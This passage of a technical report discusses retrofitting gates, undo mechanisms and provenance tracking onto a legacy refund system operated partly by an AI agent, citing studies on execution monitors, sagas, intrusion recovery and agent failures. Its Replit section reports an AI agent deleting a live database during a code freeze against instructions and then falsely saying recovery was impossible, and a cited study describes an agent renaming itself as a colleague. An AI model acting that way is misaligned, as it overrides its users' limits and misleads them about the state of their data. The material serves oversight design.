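| Average response of the old system | 3.8 ms | 3.9 ms | 572 ms | 479 ms |
| Average response with a 2-second delay in the AI component | 3.7 ms | 3.8 ms | 2,441 ms | 2,427 ms |
| Responses without the AI content when the component returned errors | Not applicable | Not applicable | 100% | 100% |

The client library made the code tidier than the direct call did, but the two performed about equally badly, with no statistically significant difference in normal response times. Both made the old system wait for the language model, which caused most of the added half-second, so a gate with fixed rules should be much faster. Tallam (2026) reports in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that the core of a rule-based policy engine makes decisions in single-digit microseconds, excluding the time a request takes to travel to the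 engine and back.

The results for faults are more relevant to gates, because they depend on how the old code waits and handles errors. When the AI component returned errors, the client library and the direct call ignored them. The old system still reported success within about 7 milliseconds, but the AI content was missing from every response. A gate attached this way would fail open without anyone knowing, because ordinary health checks would show a fast, working refund system. The retailer would need a separate alert for refunds with no gate decision.

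The helper process did best because the old system never waited for it, but this also means that such a helper can only monitor. Its copy of the data was 911 milliseconds old on average, so a refund might already have gone out by the time the data reached the helper. The helper was also not completely isolated from the old system. When Faruk and Abdullah put the AI component under heavy load, the old system took about 1.5 times as long to respond because both were using the same machine.

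One researcher wrote all the versions, and the client library's only protection against a slow component was a ten-second timeout. Faruk and Abdullah acknowledge that a better library might have performed much better. Their figures show what careless integration can do, but not how common it is or how well a carefully built gate would perform.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that no gate can enforce certain rules if it can only watch a program and halt it. Schneider calls such gates execution monitors.

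Think of one run of a program as a sequence of actions, and of a rule as a test P that each sequence passes or fails. Schneider showed that a gate of this kind can enforce the rule only if it meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a sequence s has failed, nothing that happens later can repair it. If P(s) is false, then P(st) is false for every continuation t.
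- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of actions, so there is a definite point at which the gate could have stepped in.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. "No refund may exceed the original payment" is a safety property because the gate can halt the program just before the first excessive refund. The term does not cover "Every customer who returns a coat eventually gets a refund", since at any moment the refund might still be on its way. A gate also cannot enforce a rule that the agent's decisions must not depend on customers' surnames, because testing that requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done for a customer with another name.

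A gate cannot enforce every rule that meets the conditions. "Every refund must arrive within five days" meets them, because a late refund is a definite violation that nothing can undo. But halting the program on the fifth day does not send the money. The retailer would need a mechanism that can issue the refund or alert someone who can.

The limit also assumes that the gate can use only information about what the program has done so far. *Secondary use of data in EHR systems* (Yang, Hankin and colleagues, 2018) introduces a programming language whose checks can also analyse what a program is about to do. For example, a patient record system can decide whether to release data according to how the requesting program will use it. This works when the program's remaining steps can be read in advance. It is much less useful for an AI agent, because the model chooses each step as it goes along.

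Many useful rules meet Schneider's conditions but require the gate to keep a record of earlier actions. Suppose the agent issues two refunds of $70 on the $120 coat. Each is smaller than the payment, so a gate that checks them separately allows both, and the customer receives $140. To stop the second refund, the gate has to keep a running total for each order. The faulty script that refunds 200,000 orders would also pass a check on single refunds, since each refund equals the original payment. Stopping it requires a gate that tracks the day's total.

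In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent may read a confidential database and may send email, but sending an external email after reading the database could leak the data. Ordinary access permissions cannot prohibit that sequence because they don't take earlier actions into account. Tallam makes the same criticism of standard policy engines, which are designed to decide each request independently.

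When a retrofit uses several gates, they need a shared record of past actions that is up to date when each decision is made. If the console and the agent interface each had their own gate and their own totals, a customer could receive $70 through each, and neither total would show the full $140. Sharing a record also makes every decision depend on that record being available.

### Google's safe proxies

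Google describes a large retrofit that used proxies to control what its own administrators could do. Its engineers ran live systems with many command-line tools, and a mistake in a single command could stop several services at once. Adding logging and safeguards to every tool would have been difficult and expensive, so Google routed the commands through "safe proxies" instead. The proxies are part of Zero Touch Prod, a project that requires every change to live systems to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or use a logged and audited emergency bypass, which engineers call "breakglass".

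Suppose an engineer wants to stop a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's machines. The engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to a program called the Tool Proxy. The proxy logs the request and checks a policy that lists which groups may use which tools. In Google's example, members of an administrators' group may use the Borg tool only with approval from a second group, the administrators' leads. The proxy holds the command until one of the leads approves it, then runs it and sends the output back to the engineer. Google also changed the servers so that, except in emergencies, they refuse administrative commands that do not come from the proxy.

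Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) use simple arithmetic in their presentation *Zero Touch Prod* to explain why so much individual access was dangerous. If each of n people has a probability p of causing a major outage by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an assumed p of 0.1%, the chance is just under 1.4% for a team of 14 and over 75% for 100 such teams (1,400 people). If a second person caught half the mistakes, the chance for 1,400 people would still be about 50%, which suggests that approval alone is not enough and that fewer people should have dangerous access.

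Google lists several drawbacks:

- The proxies cost money to maintain and operate.
- If a proxy or something it depends on fails, administrators cannot work normally. Google runs several copies and keeps emergency contacts for the teams responsible for the dependencies.
- The access policy can itself contain mistakes, so Google provides templates and automatically generated settings.
- An attacker could try to take over the proxy. To limit the damage, the proxy passes on the identity of the person making the request and does not use powerful permissions of its own.
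- Engineers may resist losing direct access. Google works with them to make sure that they can still get in during an emergency.

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, the company set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (the reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated the result to all post-mortems. They say the savings were significantly larger than the cost of adoption.

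The estimate is useful but fairly weak evidence. It relies on reviewers' judgement of what would have happened, and it includes outages that the project would only have made less severe. Czapiński and Wolafka give neither the sample size nor a margin of error. They also do not subtract outages that the new checks might cause, which can be serious, as the 2025 failure of Google's Service Control showed. A comparison of outage rates before and after adoption would be more convincing.

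The work was still going on years later. Google (2024) explains how it reduced the use of SSH, a common way to open a command line on another machine. It first centralized the logging and control of SSH connections, then removed direct access for most staff. Where a team needed only a few predictable commands, Google replaced SSH with an interface that offers just those commands, which it considers the safest option. Teams with less predictable needs send their commands through a proxy. Engineers who need wider permissions request them temporarily, usually for less than a day. A second person must approve SSH access, with one exception for situations in which everyone would otherwise be locked out, and Google stores the keys for that exception offline. A separate check on newly deployed software covers the other main way to change Google's live systems.

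The retailer could treat its repair scripts similarly. If three common repairs, such as releasing a stuck order, account for 400 of the 500 daily changes, engineers could turn them into three fixed commands with their own limits. If the other 100 changes come from about ten scripts a day, and a colleague needs five minutes to read each script, the approvals would take about 50 minutes a day. That time is well spent because one mistake on this route could cost $12 million.

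### Making the gate the only route

Google's servers refuse direct connections, so its engineers cannot skip the proxy. Bhadane and colleagues make the same condition explicit for AI agents. Their guarantee requires every registered action to pass through the control "by credential topology, not convention". The agent has no credentials for the systems it acts on. A separate connector holds them and must get permission from the control before acting. If programmers only agreed to call the control before issuing a refund, the check would be missed whenever someone forgot the agreement or had never heard of it.

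They assume this in their proofs and did not demonstrate it in a working company. Their test replayed 42 scripted cases without a live agent. They state that the guarantee covers only the actions in the register. If someone can still edit the database directly or send money through another payment channel, the guarantee does not cover those actions.

For the retailer, the most valuable credential is the key that authorises refunds at the payment company. If only the gate had this key, the console, the agent, the batch and the scripts would all have to go through the gate. Any program that the inventory had missed would have to do the same, and its refunds would fail until it did. Complaints about those failures would reveal the forgotten route, but customers would have to wait longer for their refunds. The retailer should therefore record traffic for as long as it reasonably can before it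 withdraws the old key, and have someone ready to deal with failures on the day.

Controlling changes to the database would take longer. Each program would need its own account, without permission to alter refund records directly. Old features may depend on that permission, so the retailer could start with the payment key and then withdraw database permissions one program at a time, keeping one locked emergency account for repairs. Two finance employees could still issue refunds on the payment company's website. The retailer would have to remove their permission separately or enter it in the register as a route the gate does not cover.

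## Dealing with changes that are hard to undo

A gate on every route would still let some wrong changes through, and it would be added after ten years of unchecked changes. A wrong change becomes more entrenched the longer it stays in place, because more things come to depend on it and undoing it means dealing with them too.

### How a wrong record becomes entrenched

Suppose a repair script records the price of a popular coat as $180 instead of $120. Customers who return the coat without a receipt receive the recorded price, so each gets $60 too much. The safety gate can't catch this because, without a receipt, it has no original payment to compare with the refund.

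For the first few minutes, an engineer can fix the error by changing one number. Once the payment company has sent a refund, correcting the price does not bring the money back. That night the accounting program adds the refund to the day's totals, and a week later a manager sees how much the coat's returns cost and orders fewer coats. Meanwhile, the shop's clerks notice the wrong price and get used to subtracting $60 by hand. After an engineer corrects the record, the clerks may keep subtracting $60, which would make customers' refunds too small.

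Suppose that after a wrong price is recorded, 200 writes a day (refunds, accounting entries and so on) use it. After t days, 200t writes have used the wrong price directly. If each of these leads to another write every ten days on average, there are also about 10t² writes based directly on them.

| Time until someone notices | Writes that used the wrong price | Writes that used those | Cost to correct at $10 each (all invented) |
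|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 0 | $80 |
| 1 day | 200 | 10 | $2,100 |
| 10 days | 2,000 | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 9,000 | $150,000 |

Between the tenth day and the thirtieth, the delay triples but the cost rises fivefold.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The register that Bhadane and colleagues propose labels each operation as reversible, compensable or irreversible.

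An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state and nothing else has changed in the meantime. Putting a hold on an order is usually reversible, since a clerk can remove the hold. A refund that has reached the customer's bank is compensable, because the retailer can charge the customer for any excess. This often works only partly, because the card may have expired or the customer may dispute the charge. Emailing one customer's bank details to another is irreversible. If the agent does this, the retailer can apologise and warn the first customer, but it cannot make the second forget the details.

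Whether a change should be labelled reversible can depend on when someone tries to undo it. A cancelled order for a coat can be reinstated until the warehouse sells the last one to someone else. *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (Brown and Patterson, 2002), an early paper on undo for system administrators, notes that it is hard to separate recoverable changes from non-recoverable ones.

Quantity also affects whether a change can be undone. The retailer can reasonably pursue one customer for a mistaken refund, but if a faulty script refunded 200,000 orders, totaling $12 million, and customers returned 70% of the money, the retailer would still lose $3.6 million. The register should therefore give a time limit and a maximum quantity for each label.

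### Backups and sagas

The oldest recovery method is to replace the damaged database with a copy from before the error. This also removes every legitimate change made since. If the retailer restored a ten-day-old backup to fix the coat price, it would lose 400,000 changes to remove about 3,000 bad ones. Restoring the backup would not roll back the payment company's records, so the nightly batch might find returns that now looked unpaid and refund them again. It is usually better to load the backup onto a separate machine, look up the old price and copy only that.

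*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to undo a long process that fails partway through. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. To make this work, it may stop other programs from using the same records until the transaction ends. That is tolerable for a fraction of a second, but a refund that has to wait for the warehouse to inspect a coat might block those records for three days.

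A saga splits the long process into a sequence of short transactions, with a compensating transaction for steps that may need undoing. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. For a refund, it might work like this:

1. The system marks the return as accepted. To compensate, it would reopen the return.
2. It sends the customer $120. To compensate, it would charge the customer $120.
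3. It removes the loyalty points that the customer earned on the coat. To compensate, it would put them back.

If the system cannot complete the third step, it charges the customer $120 and then reopens the return. Other programs can use the results of each step as soon as it finishes, so the customer may already have spent the money.

Adding sagas to old software means writing a compensating action for each step, and someone has to decide what would make up for that step. The saga also runs these actions only when a process fails to finish. If the software refunds $180 for a $120 coat, every step can still succeed, so nothing triggers the compensation. Once a person or a monitor has detected the mistake, however, staff could use the same compensating action to correct it.

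### Rewinding and replaying an email system

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo system for administrators, built around an existing email server with almost no changes to the server itself. A proxy in front of the server recorded each user's requests, such as "delete this message". Storage underneath the server kept snapshots of its files.

To undo a mistake, an administrator restores the whole server to a snapshot taken before the mistake, then makes any repair, such as correcting a spam filter that was deleting real mail. The system then replays the users' recorded requests on the repaired server. Because it replays the requests instead of copying back their old results, the repaired filter can let through messages that the faulty one had deleted.

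Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If a message that someone has read disappears, the system puts an explanation and an apology in the mailbox. If someone deleted a message after reading it and the repair changes the text, the system cancels the deletion and lets the user decide again. Mail that the server wrongly rejected is harder to deal with. Once the sender has received a final failure notice, the system will not deliver the message on replay, because it has no way to detect what the sender did next. Brown and Patterson therefore sent a temporary notice immediately and delayed the final one, typically by four hours, to give an administrator time to fix the server.

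In a test with simulated traffic for 10,000 users, the system added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to typical sessions, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of logs. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. Replay ran at only 1.3 times the peak request rate, so ten days of constant peak traffic would take more than a week to replay. The test measured speed and storage but did not include administrators recovering from real mistakes.

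The proxy's record also has gaps. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) points out that this design cannot handle an attacker who avoids the recorded commands, for example by guessing an administrator's password and logging in directly. A proxy's log would also miss changes made by the retailer's repair scripts.

### Repeating only the affected work

Kim and colleagues built Retro, which undoes one unwanted action on a Linux computer without replaying everything that happened afterward. While the computer runs, Retro records which programs read and changed which files. After an administrator identifies the unwanted action, Retro restores the files that action changed and finds the programs that later used them. It reruns a program only if the input it used is now different, then checks whether the new output affects anything else.

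Retro repaired the damage in all ten of the researchers' attack scenarios. Six of the repairs needed no human help. In two more, an administrator only had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker. The other two required people to repeat work by hand. In one of these, the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, so the administrator had to redo every login session since the attack. Kim and colleagues admit that this would be impractical on a real system.

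*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to websites with a system called Warp. When an administrator learns of a security hole, Warp applies the fix retroactively and reruns the past requests that used the faulty code, so the administrator does not have to find the attack. Warp leaves a request alone if its result is unchanged; otherwise it repairs the database and traces the consequences, including what other users did on the affected pages.

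Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on a wiki with 100 users, using five kinds of attack and one permissions mistake. Warp repaired all six, and only four users had to resolve conflicts, such as an edit to a page they should never have been able to change. Warp cannot undo the disclosure of private data, though it can help find the people affected.

| Method | Result in tests | Running cost | Work left to people |
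|---|---|---|---|
| Undoable email | Replayed 30 minutes of simulated traffic | 0.45 GB of logs a day per 1,000 users | Making the repair and reconsidering some deletions |
| Retro | Repaired 10 of 10 scenarios | 35% to 127% more running time and 4 to 150 GB a day | Finding the original action and redoing some network sessions |
| Warp | Repaired 6 of 6 scenarios | 24% to 27% fewer pages served and 2 to 3.2 GB a day at full load | Supplying the correction and resolving conflicts |

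The Warp tests also measured the effect of delay. When an attack reached its victims near the end of the recorded activity, Warp reran 258 database queries and finished the repair in 18 seconds. When the same attack reached them near the beginning, Warp reran 1,800 queries in 67 seconds. Warp had to repeat 14 page visits both times. The additional queries came from other users whose later work touched the same parts of the database. Two other attacks forced Warp to repeat almost everything, which took nine to ten times as long as the original activity.

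These tests used small systems, and the researchers chose the attacks. The methods can also repair only what they have recorded. Retro cannot undo anything older than its logs, and no tool installed today can replay the retailer's last ten years. The retailer should therefore start recording requests and their inputs well before it switches on a gate. Recording adds some load and uses some storage but, unlike a gate, cannot wrongly block a refund.

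### Which actions to gate first

A monitor is most useful when errors caught early are easy to correct. If an alert led someone to fix the coat price within an hour, the retailer would have 8 later writes to correct, instead of 3,000 after ten days. An approval gate would have prevented those 8 as well, but it would have made every legitimate price change wait for a decision. If the system emails a customer someone else's bank details, an alert an hour later is too late to prevent the harm.

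Approvers' time is limited, so the retailer should use approval gates for irreversible actions first and monitor most of the others. Bhadane and colleagues follow a similar rule. If some doubt remains about an agent's reasoning, their design may let a reversible or compensable action go ahead under observation, but it sends an irreversible one to a person.

Some changes warrant safeguards even if they can be undone or offset later. A safety gate against oversized refunds is worth having because a fixed rule takes almost no time to apply, even though a mistaken refund can be offset. Bulk changes need a limit even when each change is easy to reverse. A reversible change may also need a gate if an error in it is likely to go unnoticed for weeks.

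The retailer could also delay some actions so that they stay reversible for longer, as Brown and Patterson did with failure notices. If the refund system waited an hour before sending the agent's refunds to the payment company, staff could cancel a mistaken one before then. At 500 agent changes an hour, the queue would never be very long. Most customers already wait days for a bank to process a refund and would hardly notice another hour.

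### Checking authority when an agent acts

Time also passes between an approval and the action it allows. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an AI agent is authorized to approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim now needs a senior person's decision.

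One proposed solution is commit-time authorisation, which checks an approval again when the action takes effect. The control stores every fact and rule that the approval relied on. If any of them changes, the approval lapses, even if the old value later returns. Just before a payment, for example, the control checks that the approval is still current. It must also prevent new information from arriving between that check and the payment, because otherwise the approval could become outdated before the payment goes through.

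In their replay of 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid after someone gave them. The control stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already gone out. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals let all 15 through. But the control required more human work, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other system. The control also held one legitimate action unnecessarily.

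Bhadane and colleagues deliberately made the comparison easy to win by writing the cases themselves and choosing a baseline that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that an ordinary check of current rules just before payment might catch many of the same problems. The retailer could start with that simpler check by having the gate look up the order, payment and return again immediately before it sends the money.

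### Rolling back an AI agent

Many systems for running AI agents save checkpoints, so that an agent can return to an earlier point after a failure. Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's memory and files, but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments.

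Ordinary software often prevents double payments with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. Wang and colleagues explain that this is less reliable with agents because the model writes the request afresh each time, so a key based on the original wording may not match. An agent might send one refund of $120 and, after a restore, send two of $60. The retailer could base the key on the returned item instead. It should also keep the running total for each order in the gate, where restoring the agent cannot erase it.

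Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. In the typical run, the error entered in the first fifth. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Often the agents changed their next step but kept the false assumption that had caused the problem.

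Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. The researchers also judged which controls could have reached each error.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
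| Fixed limits on the task, set at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual system before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops an agent that makes no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |

These percentages are estimates from reading the records, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. An AI model did the reading, and the study reports no check of its agreement with human readers. However, in 59% of the runs that humans had earlier labeled for where the error began, the model's choice was within one step of the human label. None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so the study cannot show how well any control limits lasting damage.

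Another case in the paper does include a lasting change. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner, then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Returning the agent to its starting point would have left the account with the wrong name.

### The Replit database deletion

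In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app for the SaaStr business community with an AI agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and running software. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions to leave it alone.

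The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a report quoted on a University of Alicante blog, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

The freeze was a set of instructions to the agent, which still had permission to delete the database. A gate on destructive commands, or an account without that permission, would have stopped the deletion however the agent interpreted its instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development databases from those used by live apps. Fortune also lists better rollback and a mode that lets the agent plan without changing live code.

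The agent's mistake about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback would also reverse database changes, so the correct answer was available without asking the agent. A retailer that lets an agent act on its refund system should write down how to recover from each serious error and practise the steps without the agent's help.

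Replit now gives each published app its own production database. According to Replit, its backup tool requires the user to type "restore" before it switches the database to an older copy. The newer data survives, but the user needs help from Replit's support staff to get it back. This confirmation is sensible because restoring the wrong backup can do as much harm as the original mistake.

### Bad changes made before the retrofit

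A new gate doesn't fix mistakes already in the database. The retailer can audit the old records, freeze the doubtful ones, correct the errors worth correcting, and accept the rest.

The audit can check old records against the gate's rules without changing the records. It should begin with records that still affect new actions, such as prices, refund limits and permissions, because a wrong price causes more errors every day until someone fixes it. Past refunds can wait longer. The audit will have to skip any rule that treats clerks and the agent differently, because many old entries do not show which of them made the change.

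Refunds larger than the original payment cost the retailer $250,000 a year in the invented figures. If the average excess is $50 and the rate has been steady, an audit of ten years would find about 50,000 of them. Some would be correct, such as an extra $60 for a ruined delivery, so the audit can list suspect refunds but should not trigger automatic charges.

A freeze stops further actions on a record while someone investigates it. Freezing the coat's price would mean holding no-receipt refunds for that coat, so that no more customers receive the wrong amount. Whoever imposes a freeze should set an end date, because customers are waiting, and should enforce the freeze through permissions or a gate, given what happened at Replit.

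Whether a correction is worthwhile depends on its cost and its chance of success. Suppose it costs $15 to review a refund and ask for the excess back. If the retailer recovers 40% of the excess on refunds from the past year, it breaks even at an excess of $37.50. If it recovers only 5% on older refunds, it breaks even at $300. On these figures, it should pursue the average error of $50 if the refund is from the past year but not if it is six years old. It may decide not to pursue some recent errors either, since the customers did nothing wrong and may have spent the money in good faith. Where the retailer paid a customer too little, it should correct the error even if doing so costs more than the amount owed.

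Staff should make each correction as a new entry that refers to the old one, so later readers can see both. Correcting thousands of records with a script carries the same risk as any other bulk change. The engineers could run the script on 20 records, check the results with the accounts department, and then run the rest in batches through the gate.

Accepting an error also takes some work. If the retailer decides not to reverse an old $180 refund on a $120 coat, someone should record the decision, the reason and the date. The gate can then leave the old refund in place and send any further refund on that order to a person. Without these records, the next audit will find the same 50,000 refunds and somebody will have to investigate them again.

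## Working out where existing data came from

The gate can compare an old refund with the original payment because both amounts are in the database, but many useful rules depend on where data came from. Suppose the retailer wants to stop the AI agent from acting on unverified information, and the agent finds an order note that reads "Customer may keep the coat, refund in full". The agent should send the refund if a supervisor wrote the note, but ask someone first if the customer typed it into a web form. The refund system stores both kinds of note in one table and records them under the same account, "app", so the gate can only accept all notes or none. Accepting all of them would let the agent act on unverified claims from customers, while accepting none would delay refunds that a supervisor has already approved.

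### How origins get mixed

Shared accounts cause much of the problem. Many AI coding agents save their work under the developer's own name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of such agents. It found 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by looking for either the agent's own account or standard phrases in commit messages. Searching for the account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3%. The larger figure is still a minimum because it omits commits with neither trace.

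Copying data can remove a correct label of its source. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) observes that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses from one program or organisation to another. If the warehouse emails a spreadsheet of returned coats and a clerk uploads it, the database will show the clerk as the source of every row. *DBOS* (DBOS Committee, 2020), a proposal for a new operating system, also gives the example of an email attachment, and notes that the owners of a long chain of programs may struggle even to list its inputs. Labels are also lost in code repositories, where developers often merge an agent's changes into a single commit, which erases the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits from OpenAI's Codex, although a separate census had counted 814,522 proposed changes from it.

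Overwriting a value erases both the old value and the record of where it came from. A "last changed by" column doesn't help much if a nightly batch updates the status of every open order, because the column will then show the batch for all of them.

Text that an AI drafts and a person signs is especially hard to label. Some doctors use AI scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used one for 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 of these. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. They also rated 356 drafts and found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. An unedited draft may be accurate, but the signed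 record looks the same whether or not the physician read it carefully.

Notes often contain both text drafted by an AI and text written by a doctor. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, an AI scribe drafted 44,589 words for 248 patients, and the doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. Notes written without AI have mixed origins too. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, found copied content in 18.3% of conventional notes from 14 emergency departments, compared with 9.4% of AI-assisted ones.

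Other AI models then read these records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested the effect on 300 hospital records that predate AI documentation. One model added a possible diagnosis that was not in the record, and another then summarised the patient's stay. The summary included the added diagnosis in about 25% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was one that rarely does. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the difference. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Of those 14, 7 had reached the summary, and 5 of these were likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

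Liu and colleagues also found that adding AI summaries to a record made later summaries slightly worse, whereas using AI to reword human notes had no measurable effect. A label should therefore show what the AI did to a text, such as summarising or rewording it, and not just that AI was involved. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that AI text stays in a patient's record through later visits and passes into new datasets. It favours explicit safeguards over monitoring after the fact.

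### The W3C provenance model

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for recording provenance. It describes the history of data using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data, such as a refund record. An activity is something that uses or produces entities, such as processing a return. An agent is any person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the term covers clerks as well as AI agents.

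Links that point back in time connect these items. The refund record "was generated by" the processing of a return, the processing "used" an order note, and the note "was attributed to" the customer. If a clerk corrects the refund record, the system adds a new version linked to the old one instead of overwriting it. To enforce the rule about unverified information, the gate could follow the links back from a proposed refund and hold the refund if they led to a customer's note that nobody had checked.

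PROV provides only a format. The retailer would still need a way to produce the records from programs that nobody designed to keep them.

### Adding provenance to existing web applications

*Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (Bates, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes DAP, a system that tracks where data came from in existing web applications. Operating system logs alone would not have been enough. An operating system can log every file and network connection, but it does not interpret database queries and has trouble separating the requests that pass through a long-running program. If a web server has answered a thousand customers, an investigator with only these logs has to assume that the latest answer could depend on all thousand requests. Changing the application would solve both problems, but it takes time and a detailed knowledge of the code.

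Bates and colleagues instead collected information around the application, in three places:

- **The web server.** They added three lines of code to Apache 2, plus a separate file, to report when the server starts and finishes each request.
- **The database connection.** A proxy between the application and the database reads each query and records which tables and columns it uses or changes. To install it, they only had to change the port number on which the database listens.
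- **The operating system.** A modified version of Linux records what each running program does, including the files it opens and the other programs it starts.

These sources use different names for the same event, so DAP matches them by process number, which identifies a running program. Bates and colleagues configured the web server to give each worker a separate number. When a query arrives, the proxy looks up which process opened the connection and attaches that number to its record. A new operating-system call converts the number into the identifier used in the Linux records. An investigator can then follow one customer's request through the web server and database to any files or programs it affected.

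In a simulated online shop, DAP raised the average response time from 29.3 to 34.5 milliseconds, about 17%. Reading a query took only 0.11 milliseconds, and most of the delay came from messages between DAP's components. The records took up 15.7 MB after six minutes, which is almost 4 GB a day. Deleting the records of requests that had passed inspection cut the total to 3.9 MB. Deleting them works for catching attacks in progress, but a retailer that wants to know next year where a note came from would have to keep them.

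The researchers also added a gate, another proxy that inspects each response before it leaves the server. It can block a response that draws on prohibited columns, such as customers' passwords. Looking up the provenance took 1.23 milliseconds on average.

Bates and colleagues demonstrated DAP on three attacks. One was an SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Attackers often disguise these commands to get past the application's own checks, but the commands must reach the database as a working query, so the proxy could detect which columns they read. In another, the attacker hid commands in an uploaded image. In the last, the attacker returned to open a command line on the server. DAP linked the activity to the remote computer responsible. The researchers staged all three attacks and give no miss rate or false block rate, so the tests show that DAP can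 trace an attack but not how reliably.

DAP's main limitation for the retailer is that it tracks columns, not individual records. It can show that a request changed refund amounts, but not whose refunds changed, because it ignores the specific values in a query. The retailer could keep the order number from each query, which would identify the record in simple cases. The log would then be larger and contain customer data that needs protecting.

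### What old logs can show

For the years before it installs a system like DAP, the retailer has to use whatever evidence survives.

| Question about an old record | Possible evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI agent change it? | The agent's launch date and request log | Rules the agent out before the launch, and often identifies its changes afterwards |
| Did the nightly batch change it? | The batch's start and finish times | A probable answer, if little else was running |
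| Which clerk changed it? | Login times and staff rotas | A probable answer, if few clerks were working |
| What was the earlier value? | Old backups | The value on the dates of the backups |
| Who wrote text that a clerk pasted in? | The original email or document | Nothing, if the original is gone |
| Did anyone check it? | Usually none | Nothing, so someone has to check it now |

The launch date is probably the strongest evidence. If the retailer introduced the agent 18 months ago (another invented figure), the agent cannot have made any changes in the previous eight and a half years. The retailer could look for the agent's later changes by matching order numbers and times in its request log with those in the database.

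Good evidence of AI involvement usually exists only where someone recorded it at the time. Kashiouris and colleagues could establish that 8.6% of 315,242 emergency notes were AI-assisted because the hospitals' data already had a marker for each note. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) relied on comments in which developers mentioned AI. Its search found 42,792 probable AI-written sections of code and 9,843 whole files, but it could not find AI-written code without such a comment.

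The retailer should also record how it reached each answer. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant whose log does this. If the assistant's tool names the file it is editing, the log labels the link between the tool call and the file "observed". If the assistant runs a script, the software can only compare the folder before and after, so the log marks the link as uncertain when the comparison doesn't show which step changed a file. The retailer could similarly label one change "agent, from request log" and another "probably batch, from time of day", and let the gate rely only on labels like the first.

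### Guessing from the text

If no log survives, the retailer might try a detector, which is a program that estimates from the wording whether an AI wrote a text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written records it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written records it does not flag.

Suppose that 20% of 10,000 order notes are machine-made and that the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It will flag 1,800 of the 2,000 machine-made notes. It will also wrongly flag 800 of the 8,000 notes that people wrote. Of the 2,600 notes it flags, only 1,800, or 69%, are truly machine-made. In general, if *p* is the share of records that are machine-made, *S* the sensitivity and *C* the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is

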